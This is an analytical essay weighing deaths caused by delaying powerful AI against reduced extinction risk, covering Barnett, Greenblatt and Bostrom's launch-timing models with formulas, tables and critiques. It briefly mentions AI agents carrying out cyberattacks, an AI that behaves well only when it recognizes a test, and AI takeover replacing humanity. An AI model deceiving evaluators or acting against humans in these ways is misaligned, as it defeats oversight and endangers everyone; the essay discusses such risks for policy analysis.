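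The case for a high estimate is that drugs take so long mainly because most fail or barely work, and both problems begin with choosing the wrong target. Researchers make that choice at the start, where AI can help. If AI understood human biology well enough to raise the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Trials of drugs with larger effects would also need fewer patients.

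AI could also find treatments that people would have missed for decades. A lead investigator on the rentosertib trial says nobody had linked TNIK to lung scarring before. If people would have taken another 20 years to make the connection, AI brought the treatment forward by 20 years even though the trials ran at normal speed. So the four-year limit applies only to drugs that people were about to find anyway.

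The first case seems stronger for the next ten years, because most of the drugs that patients will get by then are already in development, and nobody can speed up a trial that has to last a year. After that, the record of older AI drugs is weak evidence of what an AI that could do a biologist's whole job would achieve. The most useful evidence would be the phase 2 success rate of drugs found by recent models. If 70 or 80 percent succeed, in a sample much larger than ten, Amodei's forecast will look far more plausible.

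The high estimate of lives saved also depends on the more dangerous kind of AI. Narrow tools can already cut a year or two from designing molecules, but bringing cures forward by decades would probably take an AI that plans and runs research by itself.

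## Counting the deaths caused by delay

If powerful AI would lead to cures sooner, slowing its development would delay them, and people would die in the meantime. When people called for a moratorium on AI development in 2023, one Twitter user objected that terminally ill people didn't have time to wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who wanted AI development to go more slowly, thought the objection deserved serious consideration and wrote an essay on the harms of caution.

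About 150,000 people die every day, and Piper argued that good enough medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI that could do a scientist's whole job might give the world hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands. People who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of that AI's arrival. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few more years. She still favored going slower, because the risk of a catastrophe that humanity couldn't recover from seemed too high.

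Her daily figure comes to about 55 million deaths a year. She didn't say how much safer a year's delay would have to make AI to justify that many deaths.

### Later or never

The total benefit of AI is the difference between having it and never having it, while the loss from delay is the difference between having it now and having the same AI later. If an AI would end death for all 8.2 billion people alive, never building it would deprive every one of them of a longer life. Building it ten years late would deprive the roughly 680 million people, about 8 percent, who died before it arrived. Everyone else would get the same medicine a decade later.

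Predictions of a world without disease describe the total benefit of transformative AI, but most proposed pauses would sacrifice only the benefits lost through delay. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Critics sometimes confuse delaying powerful AI with never building it. For example, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes an objection about whether we should never build it and "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun".

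The difference between delaying superintelligence and never building it does shrink as the delay gets longer. Anyone who dies during the delay gets none of the benefits, and almost everybody now alive would die during a halt of 120 years. Bostrom notes that the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty with no end date, though they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so a treaty that lasted half a century would deprive them of a large part of the total benefit.

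### The exchange rate

Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, estimated the deaths caused by delay in 2025 while defending his essay *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. About 63 million people die each year, and forecasters expect about 74 million deaths in 2035, so he used an average of 68 million a year. If AI could have prevented all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would cause 680 million deaths, equal to 8.3 percent of humanity.

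He compared this toll with the deaths prevented by a pause that cut the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. One percent of 8.2 billion is 82 million expected deaths, about an eighth of the number the delay would cause. Even a two-year pause with the same effect would cause 136 million deaths to prevent 82 million. His opponent replied that the low risk figure was only a lower bound from an old post, and that a pause would probably cut the risk by more than a percentage point a year, but agreed that pausing would be a mistake if it cut the risk by less than that and future people counted for nothing.

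About 68 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.8 percent. If AI would stop every death from its first day, and only people now alive count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, when it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

The exact figure also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Call the mortality rate m, the extinction risk today p, and the cut in that risk from waiting a year d. Someone's chance of surviving is 1 − p if the AI starts now, and (1 − m) × (1 − p + d) if it starts in a year. The two are equal when

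d = m × (1 − p) / (1 − m).

For small risks, this is almost exactly m. At a risk of 50 percent, it falls to about 0.4 percentage points, because there is a 50 percent chance that the AI would have killed the people who died waiting for it anyway.

Strictly, some of the 68 million deaths shouldn't count, because they are of children born after the pause starts. About five million children die before the age of five each year, and leaving out all of them would lower the rate only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77 percentage points.

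A person's annual risk of dying depends on their age. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. If he cared only about his own survival, he should want a year's delay if it cut extinction risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. Somebody in their nineties would need a cut of more than 10 points. Most people care about relatives of other ages, which brings these thresholds closer together.

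People who accept a 1 percent risk of extinction to save a year would face that choice only until they built the AI. They would not repeat the risk every year for a century, which would give a 63 percent chance of extinction. Under the rule, they should stop waiting once another year would cut the risk by less than 0.8 percentage points, and the remaining risk could still be large. Bostrom (2026) models how long the wait should be and often finds that a brief pause just before full deployment is best.

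### Fewer lives saved, or fewer years

If AI averted only half of all deaths, the exchange rate would be about 0.4 percentage points, and if it averted a tenth, 0.08. The time that medicines take to reach patients has little effect on the number of deaths caused by delay. If every drug needed ten years of trials, delaying AI by one year would move the drugs' arrival from year ten to year eleven, which would still cause about one year's deaths.

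The cut in risk that justifies a delay also depends on G, the number of years AI adds to the average life on top of the 40 that people have left now. If AI is delayed by a year, 0.83 percent of people lose G years each, while in an extinction everyone loses 40 + G years. The delay is therefore justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.83 percent × G / (40 + G). The fraction G / (40 + G) is the extinction risk at which building AI and never building it break even.

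| Years AI adds | Break-even risk, AI now or never | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 points |
| 10 | 20% | 0.17 points |
| 40 | 50% | 0.41 points |
| 360 | 90% | 0.75 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.83 points |

So 0.8 points is the right figure only if AI makes lives enormously longer. The case of someone who is cured of cancer but later dies of heart disease belongs near the top of the table.

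The table is for a small extinction risk. If the risk is larger, waiting has another advantage, because everyone gets one more year before they face it. When AI adds only ten years of life, a 10 percent risk makes that extra year worth 0.1 years to the average person, who loses about 0.08 years to the delay. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile even if it didn't make AI any safer. When AI adds centuries, this advantage hardly matters.

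Counting deaths also leaves out what survivors lose. Including those losses can raise the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay above 0.8 percentage points. If AI didn't change lifespans but made every year twice as good, the average person would lose one of their 80 quality-adjusted years to a year's delay. The delay would then have to cut extinction risk by about 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

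If narrower medical tools kept improving during a pause, cures might not have to wait for the dangerous AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* and his replies to readers, Barnett (2026) doubts that such tools would get us far. He says more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines also needed large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks curing cancer or reversing aging will also need whole industries, and therefore AI agents that can do many kinds of work. That range of abilities is also what makes such agents risky.

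### How much safer a delay makes AI

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, and would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments are consistent with a count of expected deaths. The first delay would prevent about 820 million deaths and cause 68 million, while the second would prevent 82 million and cause 680 million.

The answer therefore depends on where real delays would fall between those two cases. Barnett expects them to achieve very little. He argues that planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would interrupt that process. He also says that AI models have become better at following instructions and that he sees no evidence they are only pretending to behave.

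A reader called titotal agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very fast. That would be a reason to go gradually. People also can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. Barnett wrote in January 2026, before the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Amodei didn't say by how many percentage points a slowdown would reduce the risk.

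Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guessed in an online discussion with Barnett that a well-timed pause of about five years could halve the risk. At the exchange rate, a five-year delay is as bad as about 4 percentage points of extinction risk, so halving the risk is worth the delay if the risk starts above about 8 percent. If it started at 20 percent, the pause would remove 10 points. Barnett put the chance that AI would kill him within 20 years at around 4 percent. By that estimate, even a pause that removed the risk entirely would be worthwhile only if it were shorter than five years.

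The two could therefore agree completely about the value of a life and still disagree about a pause. Neither has much evidence of how much a pause would reduce the risk, since nobody has tried one.

### If future generations count

On the total view, which also counts people who don't exist yet, 68 million deaths a year barely affect the calculation. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has about 10¹³ stars, and he assumed that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

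Bostrom argued that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of a billion-year future is 10 million years. The exchange rate would then be a ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk per year of delay, about 8 million times lower than the rate for people now alive.

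In the same paper, Bostrom reached a different answer for the person-affecting view. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a harm he placed in the same range as world poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, that would be a reason to hurry, and anyone who held this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against deaths from a catastrophe.

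Barnett thinks the 2003 argument does not apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the planet lifeless, but an AI that did so would presumably survive and could settle the galaxies itself. He calls human extinction by AI a catastrophe of replacement, which would be terrible for the 8 billion people killed but a much smaller loss than 10²³ lives. He also doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years, and suspects that humans will eventually lose control of the world anyway. If so, preventing an AI takeover would only delay that loss of control.

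The replacement argument relies on AI successors having lives about as valuable as ours, but nobody knows whether they would have any experiences. It also doesn't cover every way AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett, mentioned engineered diseases, which could kill everyone before any AI could run its own power plants.

The argument that humans will lose control anyway also has a weakness. David Denkenberger replied that even if humans were 99.9999999 percent certain to lose control eventually, the stakes would still be astronomical. The arithmetic supports him. One percentage point of 10²³ future lives is 10²¹, compared with the 680 million lives a ten-year pause would lose. Counting only those future lives as a benefit, the pause would be worth it unless avoiding an AI catastrophe had less than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to such a future.

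Many people would distrust the method for this reason, much as they would refuse Cowen's game, a gamble between doubling the Earth and losing everything. Barnett objects that giving potential people this much weight makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing.

### Estimates in between

Greenblatt's own exchange rate is about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk per year of delay. It is that high partly because he expects waiting to bring other dangers, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic during a pause, which could leave less careful people in charge when AI arrived. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would set the rate at 0.002 points.

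He also guessed that ordinary moral opinion would be closer to 0.1 points than to 1, because people care more about their children growing up than about ending old age. Barnett suspected it was closer to 1. Societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, which suggested to him that they care mostly about people now alive. Greenblatt answered that societies also spend very little on research into aging. Another participant thought that no government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AI a year earlier, and suggested 0.01 percent.

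| Basis | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary opinion, as Barnett guesses it | About 1 point |
| People now alive, if AI ends all deaths | 0.8 points |
| Greenblatt's own view | 0.1 points |
| What society would accept, as his critic guesses it | 0.01 points |
| Greenblatt's view, with deaths as the only cost | 0.002 points |
| Total view in *Astronomical Waste* | 0.0000001 points or less |

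These are one-line judgments from people who think about AI a lot, and the guesses about ordinary opinion don't come from surveys. Survey answers might also depend on the wording, because refusing to add a 0.1 percent risk to speed up AI may feel quite different from accepting a year's delay to remove a risk of that size.

### Harm or forgone benefit

The exchange rate treats a death during a delay and a death caused by AI as equally bad. Barnett thinks blocking a cure harms the people who would have received it. He argued that if he had cancer and somebody stopped the cure from arriving in time, it wouldn't matter to him whether they called his death a "foregone benefit".

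One critic replied that patients don't sue a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, or an agency that turns down a grant, but they do sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer. Barnett answered that a law against developing AI is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The critic agreed that this would harm the patient, but said that a surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would harm the patient too, without anybody using force. On this view, both patients have a claim to the surgery because they were already on the operating table, and nobody has a similar claim to a drug that doesn't exist yet.

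Barnett asked why lawsuits mattered when the person was dead either way. The critic conceded that the person had been harmed, but blamed the disease. The critic objected mainly to the word "harm" because it implies that regulators are responsible for the deaths, which makes a pause harder to justify than if people said it had a "cost in lives."

Both sides use the same count of 68 million deaths a year, but they may weigh each death differently. People who think killing is worse than failing to save will want a lower exchange rate, since a company that releases an AI that kills everyone has killed them. If a death caused by AI counts eight times as much as a death from disease, the rate drops from 0.8 points to 0.1. Barnett's surgeon example is a reason not to lower the rate, because it implies that the government is also responsible for deaths during a pause.

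Medicine already accepts some deaths from delay, since some patients die while a drug that might have saved them is still in trials. But a patient can usually decide whether to try an experimental drug, whereas nobody could opt out of an AI that put the whole world at risk.

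## Bostrom's life-expectancy model

Bostrom compares the world to a patient with advanced heart disease who is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but success brings many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon but might die before finding one. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits AI development better than Russian roulette, which some critics have used, because a healthy person can refuse to play that game.

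Refusing to build transformative AI isn't safe, just as refusing treatment isn't safe for the heart patient. The researchers Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, just later. But the heart patient risks losing only months of life, while the average person risks losing about 40 years. To work out how much that difference matters, Bostrom builds a series of models. They count only people alive now (the person-affecting view) and set aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

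### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. To estimate people's remaining years, Bostrom subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result to 40. He assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

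The general formula uses the yearly mortality rate before launch (m₀) and after it (m₁), and the quality of a year of life before (q₀) and after (q₁). At a constant mortality rate m, people have 1/m years left on average. Launching now is therefore better than never launching when the extinction risk p satisfies

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

| Years left if AI succeeds | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
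|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Bostrom has since said that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The exact number makes little difference, since 400 years would still give a break-even risk of 90 percent.

The break-even risk depends much more on the alternative to launching now. Suppose people could launch the same AI ten years later with no risk. At a mortality rate of 1 in 40 per year, about 22 percent of them would die during the wait, and the rest would get their 1,400 years. Counting the years lived while waiting, the average person could expect about 1,099 years. Launching now gives 1,400 × (1 − p), which is less than 1,099 when p is above about 21 percent, compared with a break-even risk of 97 percent when the alternative is never launching. If the later launch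 still carried a 5 percent risk, the break-even risk would be about 25 percent.

### The best time to launch

Nobody can promise a safe launch in ten years, so Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research lowers the risk gradually, at a steady rate k. Bostrom compares what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer, measuring both in years of life per year of waiting.

People gain k × p / m₁, because the risk drops by k × p and a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years. They also gain the year they live through while waiting. On the other side, each person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, and so of losing (1 − p)/m₁ years. At the best moment to launch, gains and losses are equal:

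k × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁.

Solving for p gives the launch point, the risk at which people should stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.10, the launch point is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.5 years to fall that far.

This is a calculation from Bostrom's assumptions, but it agrees with the formula in his first appendix, which gives the waiting time directly:

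t = (1/k) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the starting risk. His table has 9.4 years for this case. The small difference arises because he cuts the risk by exactly a tenth each year, which corresponds to a k of 0.105.

In this example, launching at once gives the average person 700 expected years, and launching after 9.5 years gives about 899. But waiting 40 years gives only about 536, because 63 percent of the people in the model would have died by then, even though the risk would be below 1 percent.

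The table gives the best waiting time for other starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure comes from Bostrom's formula. His table gives 14.3 years for the same case, which appears to be an error because it repeats the figure for a starting risk of 80 percent.

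In the model, the optimal wait is short when safety improves quickly, because the safety work is soon done. It is also short when safety improves very slowly, because people would die during the wait for almost no reduction in risk. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, launching is optimal once the risk is at or below 69 percent, so a system with a 50 percent risk should be launched immediately. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

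The launch point doesn't depend on the starting risk, so people who repeated the calculation every year would keep getting the same launch date, as long as safety improved as expected. Real people might still delay the launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not yet", and thinks a single international body in charge of the launch could behave the same way.

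### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a quality of life that doubles after launch, and risk aversion over years of life, with γ at 0.26. The table adds these one at a time, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The waits are Bostrom's figures, and the break-even risks and the first three risks at launch follow from his formulas.

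| Model | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With life also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With γ = 0.26 as well | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting more than halves the break-even risk, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. It also favors waiting longer, but only by about two years.

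Better lives after launch shorten the wait, but only to a limit. If life after launch were infinitely good, the launch point would be (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), where ρ is the discount rate. That is about 34 percent in this example, so people starting at a 50 percent risk should still wait about three and a half years. Waiting only puts them at risk of dying before they get the infinite benefit, and that risk is smaller than the improvement in safety.

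A higher discount rate always favors a later launch if quality of life stays the same, but it can favor an earlier one if life after launch is much better, because impatient people want it sooner. In the infinite case, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the launch point from about 19 to 34 percent.

Risk aversion adds 1.7 years to the wait. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the results radically, but the highest value he tries for γ, the risk-aversion parameter, is 0.35. At γ = 1 or above, his formula gives zero remaining years a value of minus infinity, so no immediate risk of death would be acceptable, however long the potential life. The studies behind his lower values cover ordinary lifespans, and it isn't clear that the same γ applies to a gamble involving 1,400 years.

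He also applies risk aversion (γ) only to the gamble with AI, after averaging over ordinary deaths. A person in the model therefore dislikes the risk of dying at launch more than an equal risk of dying from a heart attack while waiting, which slightly favors waiting.

### The mortality rate

The rule for when to launch depends heavily on m₀, the mortality rate before launch, and Bostrom's figure of 1/40 is too high. At that rate, 2.5 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive, or about 205 million, would die every year. The true number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, as his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies.

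The error comes from using average remaining life expectancy, about 40 years, for two purposes. It is the right figure for comparing launching now with never launching, but the timing rule uses only the share of people who die in the next year. If everyone faced the same risk of death every year, an average of 40 years would mean that 2.5 percent of people die each year. In reality the risk is low for most people and rises steeply with age, so most of the deaths are decades away.

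With m₀ at 0.8 percent and the rest of the example unchanged, the launch point falls from 19 to about 7 percent, and the wait grows from about 9 to about 20 years. The model counts only people now alive, so the rate would rise as they aged. At 1.2 percent, the launch point would be about 10 percent and the wait about 16 years.

The same correction applies to the comparison with a safe launch in ten years. At an annual death rate of 0.8 percent, about 8 percent of people would die before the launch, and the break-even risk of launching now would be about 7 percent instead of 21 percent.

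The correction matters less once the model includes discounting and better lives, because people then have reasons to launch early besides the risk of dying. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, the launch point falls from 25 to about 16 percent and the wait grows from 6.7 to about 11 years.

Bostrom doesn't compare his mortality rate with actual deaths. He notes that old people face a much higher risk of dying than young ones, and he tests what happens if mortality falls or doubles when the AI is ready. But the fall represents a medical breakthrough, and none of his tests starts from today's death rate.

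### A short pause once the AI is ready

The model so far assumes that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a constant rate. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before the AI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of this pause, when researchers can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

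In one scenario, the AI is ready now and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years (about three and a half months), then by 25 percent over the next year, by 5 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. The earlier adjustments for discounting, quality and risk aversion still apply. The best pause is then 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. After a pause of 1.3 years, a starting risk of 50 percent falls to about 26 percent.

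The same three pause lengths recur in Bostrom's results, and each pause ends exactly when he assumes that progress will slow down. The results show that people should stop waiting when further research no longer justifies the delay, but he has no evidence for when that would be. If the early burst of progress didn't happen, or lasted three years instead of one, the best pause would be different.

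The assumed burst also gives people a reason to build the AI sooner. Suppose the AI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until the AI is ready. If people could skip those five years, the best choice in the model is to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch would be about 26 percent, compared with about 20 percent if they had let the five years pass. At the high mortality rate Bostrom uses, launching earlier is worth the six extra percentage points of extinction risk.

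Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should move quickly until the AI is ready and then slow down before deploying it. In September 2026, Amodei called for extra time before models reach critical capabilities, a period when Bostrom expects research to accomplish less.

### Testing the AI before launch

All these models assume that people know the size of the risk. Bostrom drops that assumption in another version, where the true risk when the AI becomes ready is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. An AI with a risk of r fails each test with probability r, and the researchers update their estimate of the risk after each test.

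An AI with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five, so one test can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. But repeated failures show that a system is very dangerous.

Testing lets people launch early if the results are good and hold back if they are bad, so the best plan no longer has a fixed date. If the AI is ready now and safety follows the schedule described above, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario where safety improves faster after the first 1.3 years, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises in both cases in his model, because people launch safe systems sooner and wait longer with dangerous ones. The gains range from 0.06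 to 3.6 percent across eight scenarios.

Bostrom attributes the small gains to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive, and says that real tests could also guide research. But real tests might be worse than the ones he modeled. An AI that behaved well only when it recognized a test would pass while remaining dangerous, whereas in his model a dangerous system is always more likely to fail than a safe one. Tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when an AI fails.

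### Who should want an early launch

The best date depends on a person's age, health and current quality of life. At a yearly mortality rate of 0.2 percent, roughly that of a 25-year-old American man, the rule puts the launch point at about 1 percent in the running example. At a rate of 10 percent, roughly that of an 85-year-old American man, the launch point is about 50 percent. The older man would want to launch immediately, while the younger man would want to wait for decades, although his mortality rate would rise as he aged.

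People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. Many economists and philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch than his other models do, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier.

Bostrom notes that this argument holds even though poor countries have younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The best launch date also depends on who counts as badly off. If the worst-off are those with the fewest years left, old people get more weight and the launch should come sooner. If they are those who have lived the shortest time so far, children get more weight and it should come later. He rejects the second view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die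 at 30 without a treatment. If there is only one dose, he thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

The view that would delay the launch most is one Bostrom calls the "full cup", in which a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. It would remove much of the benefit of living to 1,400 and leave young people with the most to lose. Bostrom thinks it appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people over 80 value the time they have left, but it provides little evidence about whether they would value a 900th year.

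Most people also care about others. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Is 97 percent a recommendation?

The 97 percent figure attracted the most criticism, and some readers took it as advice to accept almost any risk. Bostrom replied that it is only the highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be a mistake. He built the other models because the simple one leaves out risk aversion and differences between people. He also writes that the paper's analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

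That defense is fair, but the abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which makes the paper easy to misread. Bostrom also seems to have been unsure how strongly to state his claim. The copy on his website says it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if people develop superintelligence reasonably soon, while the copy he posted for discussion says only that this "becomes plausible".

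In his later models, people launch at much lower risks, but these are still high by the standards of any other technology. In the example with discounting, better lives and risk aversion, they launch at a 21 percent risk of killing everyone. When the model uses a more realistic mortality rate and counts only years of life, they launch at about 7 percent. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on moral questions that the models don't address.

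### Killing 97 percent of people for certain

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore exactly as bad as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option horrifying. The reader argued that the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

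The same argument applies to Bostrom's more cautious models. Launching at a 19 percent risk would be equivalent to killing about 1.6 billion people for certain. Jones acknowledges that his welfare model has the same feature.

Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected results were the same. He added that random selection gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some people care about.

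His answer explains why certain death for 1.6 billion people could be wrong in a way that a shared gamble isn't. It doesn't address the reader's other point, that extinction is worse than the death of most people because it prevents everything that would have followed. His model can't represent that difference because it gives no weight to anyone born later.

### Medicine without superintelligence

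Bostrom's 40-year figure assumes that medicine stays roughly as it is unless somebody launches superintelligence. Critics pointed out that ordinary research, or AI too limited to be dangerous, might extend lives considerably within the next few decades. People would then have time to wait for superintelligence.

The paper tests what happens if mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the AI is ready but before anyone deploys it. If the AI is ready now and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. The increase is limited because people in the model still want the better life that comes after launch. If mortality doubles instead, because of new weapons or a war, the best pause stays at 1.3 years, though it falls to about half a year if the risk starts at 20 percent.

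Expecting a breakthrough could be enough to justify a delay. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of decline from aging will fall by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people now alive would still be living.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one reader thought was a serious omission in a paper that models everything else in so much detail. A 10 percent chance would change little, but a 60 percent chance could change the answer completely. Bostrom argues that a large fall in mortality is unlikely to come quickly, because new medicines have to get through trials and then reach billions of people. Replying to critics, he added that progress against aging has been slow so far. He said that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, that would be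 another reason to pause as late as possible.

His point about trials is reasonable, because drugs take a long time to reach patients. It also applies to medicines discovered by superintelligence, but the model assumes that mortality falls on the day of launch. However, a ten-year delay after launch would lower the break-even risk only from 97 to 96 percent, since people who survived the delay would still live centuries longer.

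### Leaving out future generations

The strongest criticism concerned the choice to count only people alive now. Some readers found it indefensible to risk humanity's survival to extend one generation's lifespan. Others noted that counting only living people largely settles the answer in advance, because each person then loses at most 40 years of life through extinction, while success is worth 1,400.

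Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies, as he did for future generations in *Astronomical Waste*. He says he had planned to cover future generations in the paper too, but left them out because it was already long. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

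Critics replied that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. Most people now alive want their children to have descendants and would mind if humanity ended, so a model of their interests should include that. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on any theory about the value of people who don't exist yet. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences but thought they belonged in the separate analysis he hadn't written.

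One critic suggested testing the effect of a small concern for the future by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations. In the running example, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 7 percent. The delay is so much longer because expected years fall slowly after the best launch date, so giving up a few of them allows a long wait.

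### Why the best date isn't a policy

Even if everyone agreed on the best date, nobody controls when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people refuse to pause again when it would help more. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military programs. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI abilities afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

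He considers a pause by the leading company the least likely to cause these problems, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the leader's advantage at a few months at most, and many of the pauses in his results last more than a year. A pause longer than the leader's advantage would need agreement between companies or governments, such as a deal between the United States and China to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify it. Such an agreement brings back the risks of cheating and of a ban that nobody can lift.

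## Putting a dollar value on longer lives and on avoided extinction

Bostrom's models measure everything in years of life, so they can't show what people would pay for those years or for a lower risk of extinction. Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death when they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth its cost. Economists have used the same price to value longer lives and, more recently, the avoidance of extinction by AI.

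### The value of a statistical life

Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life from wages. They compare jobs that need similar skills but differ in danger, and work out how much more the riskier ones pay. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000. On average, the extra risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

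Other economists ask people in surveys what they would pay for a slightly safer car or a cleaner water supply. Both methods have problems. Workers may not know how dangerous a job is, and those who choose dangerous jobs may mind risk less than other people. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amount they name, and many give much the same answer when the cut in risk is twice as large.

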